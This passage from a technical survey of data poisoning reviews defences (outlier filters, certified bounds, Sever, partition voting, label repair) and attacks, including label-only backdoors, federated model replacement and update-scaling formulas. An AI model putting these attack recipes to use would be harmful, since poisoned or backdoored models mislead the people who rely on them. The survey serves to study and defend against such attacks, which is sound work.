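- The neighbourhood comparison removes an example if the most common label among its nearest neighbours changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size.
- The clustering defence measures how far examples with the suspect label lie from the centre of the other class, sorts these distances into clusters and removes the nearest cluster.
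- The distance threshold removes every example with the suspect label that lies too close to the other class's centre.

In tests on the digits 4 and 6 and on photographs of aeroplanes and ships, the proximity defence and the distance threshold found every injected point and removed no clean ones. The neighbourhood comparison found nearly all the injected points, but about 45% of the digits it removed were clean.

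These perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same attack, and they poisoned 20% of the data. By default, the proximity defence averages the distances to the nearest tenth of the data set. When 20% of the data is poisoned, all those neighbours can be poisoned points, but at 3% at least seven in ten must be clean. The tests also did not include adaptive attackers, who could spread the poisoned points more widely. In the small example, the proximity defence would flag the group around 9, which the ordinary neighbour filter missed. But an attacker who knew both defences' thresholds could try to choose a spacing that falls between them.

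### A limit on the damage, and poison that moves the centres

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter. Suppose that the attacker injects ε points for every clean one. For any model θ, let

U(θ) = average clean loss of θ + ε × highest loss of θ on any permitted example.

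The poisoned model's loss on the clean data cannot exceed U(θ), for the same reason that the size of the permitted range limits the damage. The limit based on size used only the clean model, but any θ gives a valid limit, so the defender can search for the lowest. Suppose ε is 3%, and the clean model has an average loss of 0.04 and a worst permitted loss of 4. The limit is then 0.16. Another model, with an average loss of 0.06 but a worst permitted loss of 1.5, lowers the limit to 0.105, so no attack could push the error above 10.5%.

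To find the lowest limit, the algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example with the highest loss and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The examples it finds also form an attack, and the damage from this attack shows how close the limit is to the true worst case.

The limit assumes that the training set is large enough for the loss on clean training data to approximately match the loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove honest examples that matter to the model. The calculation also needs the clean data, so a defender can use it to certify a filter on a particular data set before an attack, but not to check whether a data set that is already suspect is safe.

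Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the defender knows the true class centres and removes any point too far from its own centre, measured either directly or along the line through both centres. With 30 injected points for every 100 clean ones, the error of a support vector machine could not exceed 7% when separating the digits 1 and 7 or 10% when separating dogs and fish, and no attack they tried pushed it above 4%. But on IMDB reviews, three injected points for every 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have many irrelevant features, which give the attacker more room to place points that the filter accepts.

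Real defenders have to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. If a fraction p of a class consists of injected points at distance D from the honest centre, the estimated centre moves by pD towards them. In the small example, suppose the attacker injects nine points at 9 and none at −27. Half the class is then poisoned, so its centre moves from 0 to 4.5. The injected points now score 4.5, below the threshold of 5, so the filter keeps them but removes the honest examples from −4 to −1. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the centre would move by only 0.27.

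With up to five injected points for every 100 clean ones, Steinhardt and colleagues could certify both image data sets using estimated centres. With 30 for every 100, an attack on the digit data set raised the error to 40%, far above the 7% limit that holds when the defender knows the true centres. Koh and colleagues explain that this much poison can rotate the line between the centres, so the centre-line filter measures distances in the wrong direction.

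### Sever: filtering by combined pull

Koh and colleagues point out that for some ordinary distributions, including the multivariate bell curve, even a perfect model of the honest data cannot stop an attacker from shifting the data's averages. Suppose that honest examples have 100 independent features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These examples typically lie about 10 units from the centre, and their probability density depends only on that distance. If the attacker places 3% of the data 10 units from the centre in one direction, each injected point is as plausible as a typical honest example. Together, the injected points move the average by 0.3 units in that direction.

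The injected points do leave a trace in the variance, which rises from 1 to about 3.9 in that direction. Sever, a filter from robust statistics, looks for this kind of trace. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply it to gradients instead of features, because a point can harm the model only through its pull on the parameters. Their method repeats five steps:

1. Train the model on the current data.
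2. Compute each example's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. If the scores add up to more than a set limit, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove the examples above it and start again. Otherwise, stop.

When training reaches a minimum, the examples' gradients cancel out. If three poisoned examples among 100 each have a gradient of 9.7 in one direction, the 97 clean ones must average 0.3 in the opposite direction. The outlier score is the square of this value, so each poisoned example scores about 94, and a clean example with the average gradient scores 0.09. Grouping the poisoned examples does not hide them here, because several gradients in the same direction increase the variance in that direction.

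An attacker who knows about Sever has to keep the variance of the gradients low. If the honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, a share ε of poisoned examples can have gradients about σ/√ε from the honest average before they add more variance than the honest data. This shifts the average gradient by about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, which is 0.1σ with 1% poison and 0.2σ with 4%. With a probability of at least 90%, Sever returns a model at which the gradient of the true loss is no larger than a constant times σ√ε, plus any error from imperfect training. For convex losses, this also limits how far the true loss can exceed its minimum.

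Sever's guarantee does not weaken as the number of features grows, while the error of many older robust methods increases. But the guarantee requires enough data and honest gradients without extreme values, and it limits the loss without directly limiting the error rate. On Enron with 1% poison, Sever had an error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other filters and 3% without poison. The tests included the constrained attacks by Koh and colleagues, but those attacks targeted other filters. Koh and colleagues suggested attacking Sever itself to find out how robust it is.

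### Voting over separate parts of the data

A defender can also limit the influence of each example without deciding which ones are poisoned. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or deleting one example affects only one classifier.

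If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, each affected classifier can reduce the lead by at most two. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as the number of added or deleted examples is less than

(n₁ − n₂)/2.

If 250 classifiers vote 150 to 80, the lead of 70 votes makes the prediction safe against any 34 insertions or deletions of training examples. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion. The classifiers must be deterministic but can otherwise be of any kind, including neural networks. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, since it holds for inputs with a trigger. It does not cover triggers that fool the model without any poisoned training data.

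On the MNIST digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 injected images, equal to about 0.8% of the 60,000-image training set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they could certify at least half against only nine injected images, or about 0.02% of the 50,000-image training set.

The difference comes from how much data each classifier needs. A guarantee against 500 insertions requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and so more than 1,000 classifiers. Each classifier then has fewer than 60 training images on average, which can be enough to learn to recognise digits but not animals in photographs. Splitting the data into only a few parts makes the guarantee very weak. In the Bi-Iocane tests, the defence that combined five models could protect each prediction against at most two insertions, even if the vote was unanimous, while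 the attacker added up to 100 copies of each target.

If the attacker can change only labels, each classifier can learn from the features of the whole training set while using only the labels from its own part. Levine and Feizi do this in a separate version of their defence for label flipping. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers in a controlled way. Bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the data, gives guarantees that hold with a certain probability.

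*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples for an accurate prediction, no defence with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n. A defender can come within a constant factor of this limit by splitting the data into about N/n parts of n examples each, training a model on each part and having the models vote, because the attacker then has to corrupt a fixed share of the parts. If the conjecture is true, tolerating more poisoned examples requires either more data or a learner that needs less.

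## Correcting suspicious labels and training in spite of them

An image of a 7 labelled 1 is still an ordinary image of a 7, so an outlier filter that looks for unusual features will probably miss it. Only the combination of image and label is odd, because the most similar training images are labelled 7. A defence against label flipping therefore has to compare each label with the labels of similar examples. It can then delete a suspicious example, or replace the label and keep the genuine features. A defender can also leave the labels alone and train the model in a way that limits the harm from wrong ones.

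### Relabelling by neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a simple form of label repair:

1. For each training example, find the k other training examples with the closest features.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that have it.
3. If this share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise, leave its label alone.

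The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

Suppose that k is 11 and η is 0.5, so a bare majority of the neighbours decides each label. If all the honest labels in a region agree and an attacker has flipped 20% of them at random, most of an example's neighbours have the wrong label only about 1.2% of the time. One pass therefore cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 1%. But if the attacker has flipped 60% of them, the same pass raises the share to about 75%.

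Relabelling also makes mistakes where the classes overlap. In a region where 60% of programs are malicious and 40% harmless, the defence relabels about 30 of every 100 programs from harmless to malicious and 15 from malicious to harmless, so about 75 end up labelled malicious. Paudice and colleagues expect such errors to affect both classes about equally and so to do little harm overall. This is plausible if the classes are similar in size, but a rare class may be in the minority almost everywhere it overlaps with a common one.

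In tests of the relabelling defence, the attacker flipped one label at a time, always choosing the flip that most increased a linear classifier's error. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 on breast cancer diagnosis, 6.0 on the digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on the Spambase emails. With relabelling, the error was close to its level without an attack on the cancer and spam data, and slightly above it on the digits. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. A larger k helped when many labels were wrong, while a smaller k was slightly better when few or none were. Raising η weakened the defence because it led to fewer label changes.

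The defender chose k using 100 trusted examples, as many as the classifier had for training, and could have trained the classifier on those instead. The attacker also did not try to evade the defence. An attacker who concentrates the label flips can make wrong labels the local majority, as happened with the mislabelled copies of TikTok in the AndroVenom tests.

*Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees* (Nowroozi, Jadalla and colleagues, 2024) applies neighbour-based label repair to detectors of malicious web addresses. On one data set with 4% of labels flipped, the repair raised a random forest's training accuracy from 96.08% to 99.89%. This is weak evidence, since training accuracy does not measure how well the forest classifies new addresses.

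### An attack on Android detectors and two repairs

In *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems* (2020), Taheri, Javidan and colleagues considered neighbour-based relabelling too inaccurate for Android malware. They developed two other ways to repair labels and a new attack to test them.

The attacker first uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the training apps into two clusters by their features. For each app, let a be its average distance to the other apps in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. The app's silhouette value is

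(b − a) / max(a, b).

An app's silhouette value is close to 1 if the app fits its cluster well and negative if the app is closer, on average, to the other cluster. If its average distance is 6 to the apps in its own cluster and 4 to those in the other, the value is −0.33. The attacker flips the label of every app whose silhouette value is zero or less.

The number of labels this attack flips depends on how many apps in the data have low silhouette values, so the attack is hard to compare with those at a stated poisoning rate. It is also unclear whether these flips do more damage than the same number of random ones. Apps with low silhouette values tend to lie between the two clusters, which may not correspond to malware and harmless apps. If they do, the attacker is flipping labels near the boundary, which was a poor strategy against support vector machines.

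Both defences rely on trusted data. The first takes a vote among four labels for each training app:

- Label propagation links each app to its nearest neighbours and passes the trusted labels along these links until every app has one.
- Label spreading works similarly but allows the trusted labels to change a little, which makes it less sensitive to noise.
- A convolutional network trained on the trusted apps predicts a label.
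- The label supplied with the training data counts as the fourth vote.

A flipped label can survive only if at least one of the other three methods makes the same mistake.

The second defence also trains a network on the trusted apps and uses it to label the training apps. It then computes the Rand index, mutual information, homogeneity and the Fowlkes-Mallows index, which all measure how well two groupings agree. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of examples that both groupings put together or both keep apart. The defence adds one training app at a time to the trusted set and recomputes the measures. If the changes add up to no more than 0.1, it accepts the app's label.

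Taheri and colleagues tested the defences on three collections of Android apps, Drebin, Contagio and Genome. They represented each app by the system functions it calls (API), the permissions it requests, or its intents (messages between components). They used 60% of each collection for training, 20% as trusted data and 20% for testing. The table shows the accuracy of a convolutional network.

| Data and features | No attack | Attack | Neighbour relabelling | Vote | Clustering measures |
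|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, API | 98.5% | 83.4% | 82.7% | 91.3% | 97.8% |
| Drebin, permissions | 87.1% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Drebin, intents | 78.4% | 68.9% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| Contagio, API | 98.0% | 75.6% | 78.1% | 88.9% | 98.0% |
| Contagio, permissions | 98.0% | 71.7% | 70.5% | 92.5% | 97.7% |
| Contagio, intents | 96.8% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| Genome, API | 99.5% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 84.8% | 99.0% |
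| Genome, permissions | 94.6% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Genome, intents | 99.2% | 94.5% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% |

The paper's abstract claims that the clustering defence improves accuracy by up to 19% over neighbour relabelling, the best earlier method. In these results, the improvement ranges from 0.8 to 27.2 percentage points, with an average of 12.6 and a median of 8.2, so 19 is neither the maximum nor typical.

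The comparison is also uneven because neighbour relabelling takes its new labels from the poisoned training set, while the other two defences learn from a trusted set one third its size. It also lacks a detector trained only on the trusted apps, which would show how much the repair adds.

The clustering check may contribute very little. One fifth of Contagio's 28,760 apps is 5,752, and adding one app to a set of that size can change the Rand index by at most 0.00035. The other measures should also change very little, so a limit of 0.1 would accept almost any label. It is unclear from the published procedure whether the check applies to the supplied label or the network's prediction. Accepting nearly all the supplied labels would leave the poisoned labels in place, so the high accuracy suggests that the new labels come from the network trained on trusted data.

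Serious errors are also easy to miss when looking only at accuracy. On Drebin's intents, the detector trained on clean labels had a false positive rate of 86%, so it misclassified most of the apps in one class. On Genome's API features, the vote raised accuracy from 72.1% to 84.8% but also raised the false positive rate from 54% to 86%.

### Support vector machines that expect wrong labels

If the defender does not trust any repair, the training method itself has to tolerate flips. A support vector machine chooses its dual weights α by minimising

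½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σ αᵢ,

with every weight between 0 and C and equal total weight for the two classes. The labels enter this formula only as products yᵢyⱼ. When Biggio, Nelson and Laskov introduced their label-flipping attack in 2011, they also proposed a defence that replaces each product with its expected value under random noise. If every label flips independently with probability μ, the expected product of two different labels is (1 − 2μ)² times the true one. The product of a label with itself is always 1.

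With μ = 20%, the terms that link different examples shrink to 36% of their original size, while the terms in αᵢ² stay the same. The squared terms penalise large weights, so training spreads the weight over more examples and each label matters less. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, object that the method assumes every label is equally likely to flip. This assumption fails when an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

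Their alternative, FLORAL, simulates an attack during training. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their current dual weights.
2. Select those with the largest weights and flip the labels of a random half of them.
3. Take one small step that improves the weights for these labels, then adjust the weights to satisfy the constraints.

The next round starts again from the supplied labels and makes new flips, so the model cannot depend too much on any one influential label.

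The simulated attack differs from the strongest real attacks, which often flip the labels of examples with zero weight. But flipping such a label tends to give the example a large weight, so FLORAL is then likely to select the example and flip its label back. On Moon, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, the simulated attack flipped back 25–35% of the poisoned labels.

The table compares accuracy at the end of training on Moon and on the IMDB film reviews. All four methods use an RBF kernel.

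| Data and poisoning rate | Plain machine | Noise-aware machine | Neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, clean | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moon, 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Moon, 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Moon, 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| IMDB, clean | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDB, 25% | 88.9% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
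| IMDB, 40% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

FLORAL helped considerably on Moon when many labels were wrong, but on IMDB its advantage over a plain support vector machine was always less than one percentage point. Bal and colleagues emphasise a larger gain over RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned on the poisoned labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 77.2%, while a plain support vector machine using RoBERTa's features reached 85.8%, so most of FLORAL's gain comes from using a support vector machine on those features. At the same rate, neighbour relabelling did much worse than no defence, probably because flipped labels were the majority in many neighbourhoods.

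Bal and colleagues also tested FLORAL against several published label-flipping attacks, but they acknowledge that it might be less effective against others. FLORAL does not guarantee that a prediction will withstand a given number of flipped labels.

### What a label-flip certificate guarantees

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) attach a number r to each prediction and certify that the model would make the same prediction if any r training labels were different. If an attacker has flipped at most r labels, the prediction is therefore the one that the true labels would have produced. That prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test examples whose prediction is both correct and certified against a given number of flips.

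Randomised smoothing adds noise of its own. It flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier on the result and records its prediction. The final prediction is the one that would win a vote over all possible random flips. Let p be the winning label's share of that vote. An attacker who changes a few labels only slightly changes how likely each noisy training set is, so a large majority cannot disappear. The prediction is safe as long as

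r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

For p = 99%, the certificate covers 19 flips if q is 40% but none if q is 10%. More noise (a higher q) makes the attacker's flips matter less, but it also makes a 99% majority harder to reach. With q = 10%, covering even six flips requires that only about one in six billion votes go against the majority. Confirming this would take an impractical number of samples.

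Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using least-squares classification. This method predicts label 1 if a weighted sum of the training labels, each 0 or 1, is at least one half. The weights depend only on the features, so the defender computes them once for each test example. A standard inequality for sums of independent random quantities then gives a lower bound on p. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, but the features must come from a source that the flipped labels cannot influence, such as a network trained on other data.

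On the photographs of dogs and fish, 23 flips among 1,800 labels were enough to change an undefended network's prediction for more than 99% of the test images. With smoothing, certified accuracy at 23 flips was 81.3%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training set. The defence can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On the digits 1 and 7, the smoothed model's accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended model.

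### Counting the flips exactly

The smoothing certificate gives a safe number of label flips, but the true limit may be higher. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) calculates the true limit for very wide neural networks. It uses the equivalence between training such a network with a suitable loss and training a support vector machine with a particular kernel. The calculation is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

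Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made it much faster by choosing a very small penalty C. They use a support vector machine without the constant b, so the two classes need not have equal total weight. If

Σⱼ |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1/C for every training example i,

then every example has the maximum weight C, whatever the labels are. The prediction for an input x is then simply the sign of Σ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

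With two classes, the best attack is easy to find. Suppose the training examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2 to this sum, for a total of 8. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping one of the 3s lowers the sum to 2, and then flipping the other lowers it to −4. Changing the prediction therefore takes two flips, and the certificate covers exactly one.

On CIFAR-10, this method could certify some correct predictions against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. Levine and Feizi's defence, which splits the training data among many classifiers and has them vote, certified none beyond 500. The small C may lower accuracy on clean data, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy stayed competitive. The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but it becomes more accurate as real networks get wider.

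The same work improves the guarantee for voting. Levine and Feizi assume that one flip can change any classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead count how many flips it takes to change each classifier's vote, then find the fewest flips that would change the winner. In one CIFAR-10 test, half of the correct predictions were safe against 219 flips with ten classifiers, and against 173 with 1,000. Splitting the data into 1,000 parts leaves each classifier with few examples, which can make its vote easier to change.

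### Auditing labels under a label-only backdoor

A backdoor can come from flipped labels alone, even if the trigger never appears in a training image. In the FLIP attack, the attacker trains networks on images that carry the trigger, then searches for labels that make a new network, trained on the clean images, develop in the same way. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10. Flipping 3% of the labels made a network classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

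Dey and Islam tested ways to find the flipped labels without any trusted data. One score is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. They tested this score on a dog-to-cat backdoor, varying only the features used to find the neighbours. The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one; 0.5 is no better than chance.

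| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

A network trained on the poisoned labels learns to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, where their labels look normal. The last row is only a control, because a defender with clean labels would have nothing to audit.

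The most effective score measured how much better an image's DINOv2 features matched the average for another class than the average for its labelled class. Dey and Islam deleted the highest-scoring images and retrained the network. For trucks and deer, deleting 6% of the training set cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE, a defence that searches the poisoned network's own features, reduced it to 1.0% but deleted 20% of the training set. For dogs and cats, the attack's success rate was 24.3% after Dey and Islam's audit and 51.3% after SPECTRE.

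A better ranking of suspicious labels did not always produce a safer model. On images of dogs and cats, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951). But after each method deleted the same number of images, the retrained network's backdoor worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the class-average audit. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the top few per cent, where Confident Learning found fewer of the flipped labels. Dey and Islam also report smaller reversals of two or three points, but these could be chance, since results varied about as much between training runs.

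An adaptive attacker reversed the ranking of the audits. When the attacker chose flips to evade the class-average audit, that audit found only 1.4% of them, while the simpler neighbour score found 58.5%. But evasion also weakened the backdoor, which then worked on less than a third of the images even without a defence. In a further test where each audit deleted 5% of the data, the neighbour score caught 45.0% of the flips and the class-average audit 28.4%, but the retrained networks were almost equally vulnerable, with attack success rates of 22.2% and 24.2%.

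Dey and Islam also counted how many images of one class could take another class's label and still match at least half of their neighbours. No truck image could do so when labelled as a deer, and the audit removed that backdoor almost completely. For the three other pairs of classes they attacked, the counts were 72, 82 and 265, and about a quarter of the attack's success remained after each audit. A defender might therefore use the count to predict whether some flips will be hard to find, although only one of the tested pairs had a count of zero.

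These results come from one data set, one type of network and one trigger. DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10 well, so it may be less useful for medical scans or satellite images. Dey and Islam only deleted suspicious images. They suggest testing whether relabelling them or giving them less weight would remove more of the backdoor.

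## How a dishonest client changes a federated model

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data each send the server a change to one parameter. If all ten are honest and send +1, the average is +1. If one of them sends −1 instead, the average falls to 0.8, so the parameter still moves the right way but a little more slowly. If that client multiplies its change by nine, to −9, it cancels out the other nine. If three clients send −4 each and the other seven send +1, the average is −0.5 and the parameter moves the wrong way.

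Suppose a server averages the updates from ten clients, and the nine honest ones each send 1. If the tenth trains on poisoned data, it might well send −1, but it is unlikely to send −9, because real training takes a limited number of steps of limited size. In model poisoning, the client can send any number, so it can make the average equal any target t by sending 10t − 9. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear aggregation rule, including a weighted average, can withstand even one such client.

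Federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more examples. Suppose the server accepts the example counts that clients report, and nine honest clients with equal amounts of data each send an update of +1. A dishonest client can cancel them out with an update of ordinary size by sending −1 and claiming to have nine times as much data as each of them.

### Flipped labels inside clients

The simplest attackers change only the labels of their own data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) split the training images of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) evenly and at random among 50 clients. The server picked five clients per round for 200 rounds. Each malicious client relabelled all its images of one class as another, for example dogs as cats, and then trained normally. The attacker does not need to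 know anything about the model or tamper with the training software.

The table shows the drop in recall for the relabelled class, in percentage points averaged over ten runs. Recall is the share of a class's test images that the model recognises, and the poisoning rate is the share of all clients that are malicious.

| Relabelling | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs as cats | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
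| Trousers as dresses | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Shirts as T-shirts | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 |

Overall accuracy reflects little of this damage. When 40% of the clients relabelled dogs as cats, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its accuracy on all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. In another comparison, with 10% of clients malicious, recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs and rose by 3.0 for cats. The other eight classes barely changed, so overall accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points.

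An attacker cannot easily predict which relabelling will work best. Without an attack, the model mistook 200 test images of dogs for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds. Even so, relabelling aeroplanes as birds often did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats.

### When the attackers take part

When the server samples only some of the clients, the share of poisoned updates varies from round to round. If five of the 50 clients (10%) are malicious and the server picks five at random each round, about 58% of rounds include no malicious client. In the other rounds, at least a fifth of the updates are poisoned.

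Tolpegin and colleagues tested how much the timing of an attack matters. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall dropped during the attack but recovered soon afterwards. The final model was about as good as one trained without an attack, although a few runs on CIFAR-10 needed 50 to 100 extra rounds.

When the attack began at round 75 and continued to the end, the result depended heavily on which clients the server randomly selected for the last round. The final model could be badly damaged if at least one was malicious, but nearly sound if none were. It recognised 57.5% of dogs in the first case and 73.1% in the second. For coats relabelled as shirts, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%.

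Attackers may be able to raise their chance of being selected by keeping devices available when most honest users' phones are not. Google's phone keyboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by raising the chance that each selected client was malicious from 60% to 90%. The damage increased, and recall losses exceeded 20 points in some settings, but only if at least 10% of all clients were malicious. Below that share, the attacker has too few clients to fill the places in a round.

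### Reversing and scaling an update

The simplest form of model poisoning is sign reversal, in which a client trains on its real data and multiplies the resulting change by a negative number α. If f of the K clients in a round do this and all clients would otherwise send the same change, the average is that change multiplied by

(K − f + αf) / K.

Rey and colleagues choose α so that this factor is −1, so the model moves backwards as fast as it would otherwise have moved forwards. With eight clients, α is −15 for a single attacker and about −4.3 for each of three attackers.

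The attacker does not see the honest updates, so it has to estimate their direction from its own data. The estimate is less accurate when clients hold different kinds of data. *Partner in Crime* (2024) describes a more elaborate version by Fang and colleagues, who treat the choice of malicious updates as an optimisation problem and aim to push the global model against the direction it would take without an attack.

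An attacker can make a model with many parameters worse without reversing the change to every parameter. Let g be the average honest change and s the change the server makes. Honest training moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, so a small step s generally lowers the loss if the inner product s·g is positive and raises it if s·g is negative. Suppose g is (2, 1) and the attack changes the average to (−0.5, 0.5). The second parameter still moves in the right direction, but the inner product is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the loss rises.

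An inner-product attack tries to make s·g negative. If each of f attackers sends −εg, the average becomes

s = ((K − f − εf) / K) g,

and the inner product is negative once ε exceeds (K − f)/f. One attacker among ten needs a factor above 9, while three attackers need only a factor above 2.33 each. This threshold applies to plain averaging. Rules such as the median or Krum limit the influence of extreme updates, so attackers have to choose subtler ones.

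Model cancelling, another attack that Rey and colleagues tested, erases what the model has already learned. Suppose eight clients send full parameters and the current global model is w. Seven honest clients each send w + Δ, and the attacker sends −7w. Averaging cancels the terms in w and leaves 7Δ/8 as the new model, which contains only the latest round of training. The attacker needs no data, but its update is very different from an honest one.

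A client can also combine flipped labels with scaling to make up for being in the minority. *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with SMPC Model Verification Against Poisoning Attack* (2023) notes that the scaling factor needs careful tuning, because too large a factor can stop the model from learning or expose the attacker.

### Backdoors by model replacement

Scaling also lets an attacker install a model of its own. In model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, the attacker first trains a model X that contains a backdoor. If K clients take part in the round and the server averages their changes, the attacker sends

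K(X − w).

Averaging divides this by K, which leaves X − w. If the honest changes are small, the new global model is almost exactly X.

Suppose that one parameter of the global model is 5.0, the attacker wants it to be 5.6, and ten clients take part. The attacker sends a change of 6, which adds 0.6 to the parameter when the server averages the ten changes. If training has almost finished and the nine honest clients each send 0.02, the parameter becomes 5.618, close to the target. Early in training, the honest clients might each send 0.5, and the parameter would become 6.05. The attack is therefore more precise late in training.

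Honest clients can quickly undo the effect of flipped labels because their own data are labelled correctly, as the recovery after round 75 showed. They usually have no examples with the trigger, so their training does not directly correct a backdoor, although it may weaken it. Secure aggregation would also hide the unusually large update that this attack requires.

### Poison made by generative models

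Flipped labels and scaled updates can make a client look different from the others. Several recent attacks instead use generative models to make training data that harm the global model with a less noticeable change to the client's update.

*A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes VagueGAN, an attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes artificial examples and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. An earlier attack, PoisonGAN, uses a GAN to make additional realistic examples and then flips labels. VagueGAN instead limits the training so that the generator produces blurred, noisy images that still share some features with the real ones. The malicious client keeps the correct labels but replaces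 all its images with generated ones.

A suppression factor κ between 0 and 1 controls how far the generated images depart from real data. The paper derives that the generated images' distribution should equal the real one multiplied by (1 − κ)/(1 + κ). This cannot hold for κ above 0, because both distributions must add up to one. The evidence for κ's effect is therefore experimental. Raising κ from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the damage but made the poisoned models easier to distinguish from honest ones.

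The table shows the global model's accuracy when 30% of 60 clients were malicious and the data were evenly distributed. CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet are sets of photographs with 100 classes each.

| Data set | No attack | Flipped labels | Heavy random noise | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% |
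| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 46.7% | 48.6% | 39.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.3% | 42.0% | 36.2% | 29.4% |

The comparison with flipped labels favours VagueGAN, because flipping affects only selected classes while VagueGAN alters every image. Random noise is a fairer comparison, since it also affects all classes. VagueGAN's advantage over noise was about one point or less on the first three data sets, but 9.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.8 on Mini-ImageNet.

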